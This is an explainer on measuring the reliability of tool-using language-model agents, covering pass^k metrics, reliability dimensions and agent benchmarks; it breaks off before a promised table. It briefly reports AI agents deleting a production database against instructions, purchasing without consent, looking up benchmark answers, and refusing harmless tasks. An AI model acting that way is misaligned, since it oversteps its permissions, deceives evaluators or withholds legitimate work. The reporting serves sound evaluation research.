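# Reliability of language-model agents in multi-step tool use within a single language

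## What is a tool-using agent, and when is it reliable?

A tool-using agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software. It looks up a record, reads a file or changes a booking, and uses the result of each step to choose the next one. Businesses use such agents to answer customers and to write code. Because an agent can act on real accounts and files, its users need to know not only whether it can do a job but also how reliable it is, meaning how consistently it handles the same request well. Researchers have measured reliability mostly in the linguistically simplest case, where the request, tools, rules and data are all in English.

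### The loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a second program, called the harness (or scaffold), that runs tools for it. For each tool, a developer writes a name, a short description and a list of the arguments it accepts, and the harness sends these to the model with the user's request. The model replies with either ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for its next reply. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a loop that continues as long as the model's replies end in a tool call. The loop usually stops because the model has given a final answer, but it also stops if the model refuses or reaches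 a length limit.

The model doesn't run tools or see their code. It sees only the conversation that the harness sends it at each step, including the tools' descriptions and whatever they returned. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this a notation that still applies. At step t the model has the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action, and the next action comes from a probability distribution π(aₜ | cₜ). A mistaken result therefore stays in the context for later steps, and two runs that begin with the same request can take different actions because each action is sampled.

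A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start, and its trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results. A test scores the model and the harness as one unit, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Changing the harness can therefore change the score even when the model stays the same.

The backend state is the contents of the databases and files that the agent's calls can change. The agent cannot see this state directly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test, models each tool call as a function that takes the current state s and the call a, and returns a new state s′ and an observation o. A call that only reads data leaves s′ equal to s. A state-changing call alters a record, a file or an account, and in a live business nobody resets the database afterwards.

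Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The announcement of its July 2026 version reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A sample tool call in the announcement names a tool, "search", and gives it one argument, "otters".

### A partial refund

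Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes that a $14 mug in a $62 order arrived cracked and asks for a refund for the mug. The shop's domain policy, the written rules the agent must follow, allows a refund for a damaged item within 30 days of delivery, to the card used for the purchase, and only after the customer has confirmed the amount. A good run might go like this.

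| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Effect on the shop's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `find_order` with the order number | Items, prices, delivery date, card | None: the call only reads |
| 2 | Calls `get_policy` with the topic "damaged items" | The refund rule | None: the call only reads |
| 3 | Asks the customer to confirm $14 to the original card | A yes | None: a message, no tool call |
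| 4 | Calls `issue_refund` with the order, the mug and $14 | A confirmation number | Changes state: the shop pays out $14 |
| 5 | Tells the customer that the refund is on its way | Nothing | None: a message, no tool call |

Only step 4 changes the backend state, but its arguments come from the earlier steps. An agent that mistakes the order total for the mug's price will refund $62, and one that skips step 2 may issue a refund on day 45, after the 30-day limit. A programmer could make `issue_refund` reject late claims. Otherwise, the limit holds only if the model follows the written rule. Skipping step 3 is harder to detect because a refund leaves the same records whether or not the customer consented.

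Repetition is another hazard. If the reply in step 4 gets lost and the agent calls `issue_refund` again, the customer may receive $28, whereas a second `find_order` does no harm. In MCP, the maker of a tool can label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. The software on the agent's side can then skip the confirmation prompt for a harmless call and require it for a dangerous one. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the labels as only hints; a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

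Step 5 is the part the customer sees, but a message about a refund is no evidence that the refund took place. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight but should be judged by whether the reservation exists in the database.

Agents have already made mistakes with state-changing calls outside the laboratory. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. The coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

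### Capability and reliability

An agent that has refunded the mug correctly once has shown that it can do the task. Its reliability depends on whether it succeeds every time, whether it still succeeds after small changes, and whether it gives any sign when it has failed. According to Anthropic, once an agent has mastered a test, the test's purpose shifts from "Can we do this at all?" to "Can we still do this reliably?" *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary desktop software, describes the same model succeeding at a task in one run and failing at it in another, and concludes that one success cannot establish reliability. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) asks whether an agent picks the same tools in the same order with the same arguments when a request is repeated. This test is stricter, since an agent could fail it and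 still get every refund right using different tool calls.

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on a set of ten tasks. One solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two, while the other solves each of the ten tasks in four runs out of five. If each task is run twice, the first agent solves eight tasks both times. The second, if its runs are independent, can expect to solve only 6.4 tasks both times (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), and this number shrinks with every further run. Researchers write pass^k for the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of k runs. A shop could give the first agent its eight tasks and send the other two to staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way for the second agent, which sometimes fails at every task.

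Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is expensive, and split reliability into four parts. In terms of the mug:

- **Consistency:** the same request leads to the same outcome each time.
- **Robustness:** the refund still goes through if the customer words the complaint differently, or if `find_order` returns the date in another format.
- **Predictability:** the agent's stated confidence is high on the runs that succeed and low on the runs that fail.
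- **Safety:** a failure does limited harm, such as a few dollars too many and not a deleted order history.

Rabanser and colleagues hold that all four are independent of raw capability. That seems too strong if taken literally, because an agent that always succeeds and one that always fails are both perfectly consistent on their measure, though a customer would not call the second reliable. Between those extremes, we can infer very little about an agent's reliability from its average success rate, as the pair of agents above shows, and that is enough to justify measuring reliability separately.

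Failure also needs to be defined beforehand. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. "The refund agent is reliable" leaves open whether a correct payment without the customer's consent is a failure, and whether the claim covers angry customers or orders with two identical mugs. It also gives no evidence, and any existing evidence may no longer hold if the shop rewrites its policy or switches to a new model. Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That is sensible for a shop, but a test that compares only the final records would mark such a run as failed whenever a refund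 was due.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably otherwise. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews each action, but they would not accept it issuing refunds on its own.

### One language throughout

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in Mandarin and four Southeast Asian languages, separates three of the places where an agent encounters language: the dialogue with the user, the tool descriptions, and the domain context (the policy, task instructions and database contents). The baseline keeps all three in English. Other conditions change the language of only one, so that, for example, a customer speaks Thai to an agent whose rules and records are in English. A final condition changes all three.

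In the monolingual setting, the request, dialogue, tool descriptions, policy and data are all in one language. In the mug example, the complaint, the description of `issue_refund`, the 30-day rule and the product names would all be in English, or all in Thai. English fits the definition best, because even when Nguyen and colleagues translate a whole shop into Thai, they leave the tool names and ID numbers unchanged. The setting is useful because it rules out some explanations for failure. If an agent fails when everything is in English, the cause cannot be a bad translation or a mismatch between the customer's language and the database's, so it must lie in the agent, the task or the test.

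Most of the evidence about this setting comes from English. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual test of agents' performance and security, found that nearly all existing agent benchmarks were English-only. A year later, Costa-jussà (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, still described them as almost exclusively English, and *BabelArena* (2026) called them "largely English-centric", a slightly weaker claim. All three papers introduce multilingual benchmarks, which is a reason to stress the gap, but their descriptions agree closely.

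### From single calls to finished tasks

The loop took its present shape in 2022, when ReAct had a language model alternate between written reasoning, an action and the observation that followed. Its main tool was a small Wikipedia interface with three commands: search for a page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to choose which tool to call, when, and with what arguments. They had it insert candidate calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Their model could not feed the output of one tool into another, and in their tests they allowed it at most one call per input. Early tests of tool calling checked single calls and their arguments, and the field moved on to multi-step tasks later, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service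 benchmark. The turn to whole tasks and repeated runs came in 2024 with τ-bench. Yao, who had also led ReAct, and colleagues compared the database at the end of a conversation with the correct one, and ran each task several times to see whether the agent succeeded every time.

Models have improved enormously since then, and the strongest now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But their reliability has improved less than their accuracy. Across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy and only small ones in reliability, with moderate progress on customer service and hardly any on open-ended research tasks. Part of the reason may be that when a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its average rises but its results on that task become less predictable.

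Their newest models date from mid-2026 and stronger ones have appeared since, so the size of the gap may have changed. It had not closed by September, when *FIRE* (2026) tested the GPT-5.6 family on command-line tasks. The harness added short instructions or blocked certain actions at points where earlier runs had gone wrong, but did not change the model. The share of tasks that the strongest model solved at least once in two runs barely changed, while the share it solved both times rose clearly. Most of the gain came on tasks the model could already solve, but not every time.

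## How is reliability measured?

The metric pass^k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all k runs, while pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k runs. When k is 1, both equal pass@1, the average share of runs that succeed, which researchers usually call accuracy.

pass@k comes from tests of code generation, where a programmer can run several candidate programs through automatic checks and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, which need the right result every time. A shop can't let its agent pay out five different refunds and then keep the correct one. Most researchers report neither measure. They run each task once and publish pass@1, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

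### Estimating the pass rates

To estimate the two rates, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c runs that succeed, and computes

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each task, then averages over the tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. Those five runs form ten pairs, six of which contain only successes, so pass^2 for this task is 0.6. No pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 1.

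Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, but the result is too high on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 0.25. In two runs, it gets zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 or 1, which averages 0.375. The formula above gives 0, 0 or 1, which averages 0.25. The error shrinks with more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses the simpler estimator with 20 runs per task, which would overestimate this agent's pass^2 by only about 0.01 on average.

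Since n must be at least k, a pass^8 score needs at least eight runs of every task. To estimate pass^k from fewer runs, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, to the tasks' success rates. It then computes pass^k and a margin of error from the fitted curve. Both depend on how well the curve fits, which is hard to check with few runs.

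### Two agents at 70%

Two agents like the earlier pair could instead each have a pass@1 of 70% on the ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same seven tasks and never the other three. The erratic agent solves each task with probability 0.7.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Erratic agent | 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |

pass^k is the average of pᵏ over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on one task. For the erratic agent, pass^8 is 0.7⁸, or about 5.8%, and pass@8 is 1 − 0.3⁸. The steady agent has the same average score, but its pass^8 is 70%, so pass^8 cannot be calculated from a published average alone. When p differs between tasks, the average of pᵏ is higher than the kth power of the average p. For k = 2, the difference is exactly the variance of p between tasks. The steady agent's variance is 0.21, so its pass^2 is 0.49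 + 0.21 = 0.70.

For pass@k, by contrast, assuming that every task has the average success rate gives an overestimate. *The Retry Tax* (2026) compares a set of tasks that an agent solves with probability 0.5 each with a mixed set, where the probability is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the rest. With one attempt per task, the agent completes half of either set. With two, it completes 75% of the uniform set but only 59% of the mixed set, because most of the tasks it fails the first time are ones it will probably fail again.

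Real agents lie between the two extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, in twelve combinations of model, harness and settings. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If every problem had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5% and its pass@5 about 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%. Testers therefore need the results for each task to calculate pass^k, because the average score isn't enough.

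*SEATauBench* measures consistency as pass^3 divided by pass@1. An agent that always repeats its successes gets a ratio of 1. The ratio somewhat favours accurate agents: one that solves each task with probability 0.7 on each attempt would get 0.49, while one with probability 0.9 would get 0.81.

### Twelve metrics

Pass rates measure only whether repeated runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues define twelve metrics that together cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

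| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the longer length |
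| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the relative spread of cost, time and number of calls |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
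| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations, over tasks that have any |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for an even split between successes and failures. With five runs, a single differing result lowers it to 0.36. Five runs also tend to overstate an erratic agent's consistency, because a small sample often looks more uniform than the agent is. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20 on average instead of 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the preprint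 mistakenly gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree. After four readers pointed out the error, the team corrected the formula to the one described above. The preprint's outcome consistency scores are therefore too low to compare with the final ones.

Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy. Its average equals (2a − 1)² plus four times the variance of p between tasks, where a is the agent's accuracy and p is its success rate on a given task. An agent that succeeds half the time can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds 90% or 10% of the time scores at least 0.64. Princeton's *Benchmark* page shows that on the question-answering test GAIA, the most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

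One of the two metrics for actions compares the mix of actions in different runs, and the other compares their order. If one run looks up the purchase, checks the policy, and issues the refund, while another checks the policy, looks up the purchase, and issues the refund, they have the same mix of actions and score 1 on the first metric. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so they score 0.33 on the second.

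A robustness score of 0.9 means accuracy fell by a tenth, say from 80% to 72%. Since the score is a ratio, an agent with low accuracy can still score very high. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, succeeded in 20.5% of its customer-service runs and scored 1.00 for both tool faults and reworded requests, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration uses the expected calibration error. A program sorts the results into bins by confidence and computes

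calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

where n_b is the number of results in bin b, N is the total, y_b is the share of successes in the bin and c_b is its average confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* specifies ten bins, and counts a tie in confidence as half a correct pair when it computes discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. A shop could not use those ratings to decide which refunds to check. The Brier score reflects both properties, and here it is 0.79. The steady agent could reach 1 by reporting full confidence on its seven tasks and none on the other three. The erratic agent could improve only by noticing, after a particular run, that something had gone wrong.

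The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Within consistency, outcomes, actions and resources count equally. Stable resource use therefore counts as much as stable outcomes, which is a poor fit for a shop that mainly wants correct refunds. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want other weights, and suggest dropping the action metrics where varied approaches are welcome.

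They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% would still have a good average. Instead, they treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet. But their combined safety score, 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity), has the same weakness, because that agent would score 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to deploy it would also need the number of severe violations.

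### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two tests. The first, GAIA (General AI Assistants), consists of questions that are simple for people, who typically get over 90% right, but that require an agent to search the web, run code or read files. Each question has one short correct answer, and a program checks for an exact match. The researchers used 165 of these questions at three difficulty levels, from one or two steps to six or more. The second test was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. They kept the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had verified as free of errors.

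Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero where possible. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so the team ran them with their defaults.

The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One version of a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower ends in "latest census pls". In a separate set of runs, the team changed formats, for example by renaming `flight_number` to `flightNumber` or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. In another set, it injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance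 of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then reach the agent as failures, which makes this a mild test. GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

For the final version, the team blocked several ways agents could look up GAIA's answers. Some files that an agent could open contained the correct answer, and some agents went directly to websites that host copies of the test.

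Accuracy climbed over these 24 months of releases, while reliability rose only a little. Averaged over both tests, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The contrast is partly due to the scale. An agent that fails five times in six still scores 0.69, so reliability has much less room to rise than accuracy, and their rates of improvement aren't directly comparable. The GAIA result is stronger evidence because it compares reliability scores with each other.

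The paper lists several limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one harness per benchmark, so another harness could give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may be unreliable. The choice of metrics and weights is subjective. A temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximize their accuracy.

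In *New Paper*, a blog post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that they fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments, so that their expectations could not influence it. They also concede that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress is not necessarily slow in absolute terms. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They agree in principle with the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes, unsupervised work.

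### How many tasks and how many runs?

Two kinds of chance affect a score. The tester might have picked an unusually easy set of tasks, and the agent might have had a lucky day on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as

variance of the average score = (V + W / K) / n

for n tasks with K runs each. V is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only W / K, whereas extra tasks shrink everything. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run of each task cuts the variance by a third, and six runs cut it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about the limit: even exact knowledge of an agent's success rate on every task in a benchmark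 leaves uncertainty about tasks outside it.

A tester has to treat the runs of one task as a cluster, not as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two agents each attempt 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs, and both score 70%. The first is erratic, and its runs are all independent, so the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 130), or 4.0 points. The second is steady and always gets the same result on a given task, so its 130 runs give only 26 independent observations. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 26), or 9.0 points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend almost 18 points either way.

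Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(K − 1), where K is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. The steady agent has a ρ of 1 and the erratic agent a ρ of 0. At ρ = 0.5, the 130 runs would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the design effect to argue against counting repeated answers as independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the correlation arises because two runs of a task share that task's success rate, so their covariance equals the variance of the rate between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the share of variance that lies between tasks alongside accuracy, because a high share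 means that the agent behaves much the same way each time it repeats a task.

The number of tasks and runs needed depends on the question. When a tester compares two agents on a fixed set of tasks, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score on the same 500 problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. With the typical spread they found, a tester would need about nine complete runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points (80% power), 36 runs for a difference of one point, and two runs for a difference of five points.

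It is harder to show that an agent is better at this kind of task in general, because the result then also depends on which tasks were chosen. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 970 questions, even with no random variation in the answers. His example assumes evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results. Under those assumptions the formula gives about 730, because the variance of the difference is 1/12, not the 1/9 he uses. Many agent benchmarks are far smaller than either figure. Under the same assumptions, but with five runs per task and random variation between runs included, the smallest detectable gap in accuracy between two agents is about 8 points on the 165 GAIA questions and about 21 points on the 26 airline tasks. A trend across 15 models is based on more data than any single comparison,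 but small differences between neighbours in the Princeton rankings mean little.

Miller warns that lowering the temperature to reduce this noise can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce. At temperature zero, a model always correctly answers a yes-or-no question that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always misses one that it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. The results look more stable, but in his example the variance between questions triples.

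A tester can calculate a margin of error that accounts for the clusters by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the results, with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task together, and recomputing the score each time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does this with its 20 runs per task, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, implements the method. Standard formulas for clustered errors tend to give margins that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, a threshold *GYROval* takes from the econometrics literature. The 26 airline tasks are well below that threshold.

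## Does correct tool calling carry over to whole tasks?

Pass rates also depend on what a test counts as success. The narrowest tests check only whether a model writes a tool call correctly, and strong models now do this very well. Broader tests check whether the agent finished the job, and even the best agents still often fail them. An agent can make only valid calls and still pick the wrong file, address or amount.

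### One call at a time

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of tool calls. In its simplest cases, a model receives a request and the descriptions of one or more functions, and must write the matching call. A checker parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name, its arguments and their values. The checker then compares these with the expected answer. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method allows for differences in formatting and argument order, but requires values of the right type. In the refund example, the checker would accept a call that gives the amount before the item, but not one that gives the amount as text instead of a number.

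The checker doesn't have to run the function, so the method extends easily to thousands of functions. But *MAVEN* (2026) points out that the method may not capture whether a call is right in real use. A single-turn case also puts everything the model needs into the request. A model that turns "refund $14 for the mug" into a correct call hasn't had to look up the price, check the 30-day limit or ask the customer for consent.

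Some cases require several calls at once. In others, no function fits the request, and the model should make no call. Patil and colleagues found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions in changing situations and reasoning over many steps remained open problems. By October 2026, *Agent-Reflex* (2026) had described a model as close to the maximum on the hand-written single-turn cases but failing the multi-turn ones.

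The third version of the leaderboard added the multi-turn cases. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 1,000 of them, alongside 3,951 single-turn cases. After each turn, a program compares the backend state with the correct one, and the agent's calls with the smallest set that would complete the task. Some multi-turn cases withhold a function or information that the agent needs, and others place the task within a long context. A fourth version added web searches and memory tests.

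The weights have shifted too. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a page of documentation for a testing framework, lists web search and memory as together making up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks as 30%. The two sets of single-turn calls and the test for unnecessary calls count for 10% each. A model that got all the single-turn parts right and everything else wrong would score only 30%, so overall scores from this version aren't comparable with those from earlier versions.

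*Close the Loop* (2025) reports that an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on synthetic examples of tool use, scored 87.5 on real-world requests that needed several calls at once but 59.0 on multi-turn tasks. The baseline model scored 50.0 and 32.0, respectively. Both scores rose, so skill at writing calls probably helps with longer tasks, but much of the difficulty remains. These models were small even for late 2025, and the gap between the two kinds of task may be narrower for today's strongest models.

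### Finished work across many applications

BFCL's multi-turn tasks are still short. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.8 turns of tool calls on these tasks, compared with 26.8 on the paper's own benchmark, Toolathlon. Most models averaged around 20 turns on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks that draw on 32 applications and 604 tools, most of which connect through MCP.

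In one task, the agent has to grade a homework assignment. It must find the submissions in an email inbox, download the Python files, run each one, and enter a 10 or a 0 for each student in Canvas, a course-management system. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts. Even if every call is valid, the agent could give a student the wrong mark by running an older file.

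To make the tasks realistic, Li and colleagues started two thirds of them from prepared data, such as a course with dozens of students. They replaced commercial services that would be hard to reset between runs with similar open-source software on their own machines, for example WooCommerce instead of Shopify. Each task gives the agent between 28 and 128 tools, many of them irrelevant. The requests are short and leave out details. One is to update a company's candidate records from a set of résumés, but it doesn't specify the format or where to find out which jobs are still open. The agent has to think to look in the company's Notion workspace for this information. A script written for each task checks the final state.

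In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass@1 at 38.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 30.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 20.4% of the tasks in all three of its runs. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Li and colleagues' findings about errors in tool calls are likely to last longer. Every model made some calls that failed when the tool ran, perhaps because of a wrong parameter or a missing file. But models that made more of these errors were not significantly less successful overall. Li and colleagues suggest that an error message may even help, because it shows the agent how the tool works and lets it adjust its next call. For most models, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them, but this could be because hard tasks produce both more errors and more failures. Calls to tools that don't exist seemed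 to do more harm, but the leading models rarely made them.

A valid call with the wrong contents is harder to recover from than an invalid one because it produces no error message. If `issue_refund` accepts $62 for a cracked mug when that is the wrong amount, the agent gets a confirmation number and has no reason to check the refund again.

Two other MCP benchmarks fall between BFCL and Toolathlon. MCPMark has 127 tasks in five applications and also checks the final state. Its tasks are fairly long (18.5 turns for Claude Sonnet 4), but each stays within one application, and Li and colleagues criticise its prompts for spelling out the steps in too much detail. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that usually take three to six turns, and it grades the claims in the agent's answer rather than the final state. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 83.6% and Claude Fable 5 at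 83.3% in June 2026, but Google and Anthropic each used their own harness, so the scores don't show which model is better. Both scores are more than twice the best on Toolathlon, but they come from models released months later, and it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the easier test.

### Everyday tasks on live websites

*Toolathlon* controls much of the software its agents use. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead sent agents to 144 live websites to complete 153 everyday tasks, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. To make this safe, a person first completed each task and identified the network request that would make it final, such as the one that places an order. When an agent sent that request, monitoring software in the browser recorded its contents and blocked it. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that they couldn't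 make safe by blocking a single request.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared a recording of each run with the person's run and judged whether the agent had passed. Agents could take different steps as long as they submitted equivalent information at the end.

In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the best of the eight agents, completing 33.3% of tasks. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1%, GLM-5 24.2%, and GPT-5.4 6.5%. With one run per task, the best score has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. A human reviewer passed 34.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, so there is no sign that the model inflated its score by judging its own work.

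These scores are far below what the same models achieved on older tests such as WebArena, where agents use websites hosted by the testers, and OSWorld, where they use a desktop in a virtual machine. This is partly because the tasks differ. In earlier tests on live websites, agents mostly had to find information. In ClawBench, they have to copy a user's details into long forms, pass each site's checks and reach the final submission. Some agents stopped just before that last step, and some refused harmless tasks on safety grounds.

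Another part comes from bot blocking, which has little to do with whether an agent understands the task. Live websites try to keep bots out, and they can detect agents by their unnatural typing and scant mouse movement. When a site blocked an agent before it had done the required work, the run generally counted as a failure. The ranking also suggests that something besides general ability affected the scores, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.3% and the generally stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.8%. A customer who wants a table booked doesn't care why the agent failed, so 33.3% is a fair measure of the service it could provide on those sites. But it is a poor estimate of how the same agent would do with a shop's own tools, since the shop has no reason to block it.

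ClawBench, a newer set of 130 tasks, records whether an agent's final request had the right destination and type, and then whether a judge accepted its contents. On the leaderboard as of May 2026, a model listed as Owl Alpha sent the right kind of request in 63 of 130 runs but passed in only 24. In the other 39 of those 63 runs, the judge rejected the contents, as would happen if an Uber Eats order had the wrong delivery address. A test that checked only the destination and type would have given the model 48.5% instead of 18.5%.

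### Short requests and messy files

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) leave out websites and make the user's own files the main difficulty. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants into common types and had developers build 100 tasks from them. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with a workspace of 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages. Many files are irrelevant, some are out of date, and a few workspaces contain phishing emails.

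For 90 of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol judges the agent's work against a list of 5 to 13 yes-or-no criteria. Ordinary code checks the other 10 tasks. Just over half the criteria concern safety. For example, an agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a time for a clinic appointment, but must not mention the entry in its reply to the clinic. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

Twelve models attempted each task three times in each of five harnesses, at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, which leaves 59 combinations of model and harness, each with nine attempts per task, for a total of 53,100 runs. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports 13 models and includes Nvidia among the developers. Koc (2026), in the foundation's announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*,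 names the same 12 models as the paper, none of them from Nvidia. Koc and colleagues plan to test Nvidia's Nemotron models in a follow-up study, which may explain the discrepancy.

The table gives results for seven of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort levels. The last column shows pass@1 after the researchers dropped criteria about outdated information and criteria that require the answer to name its source files.

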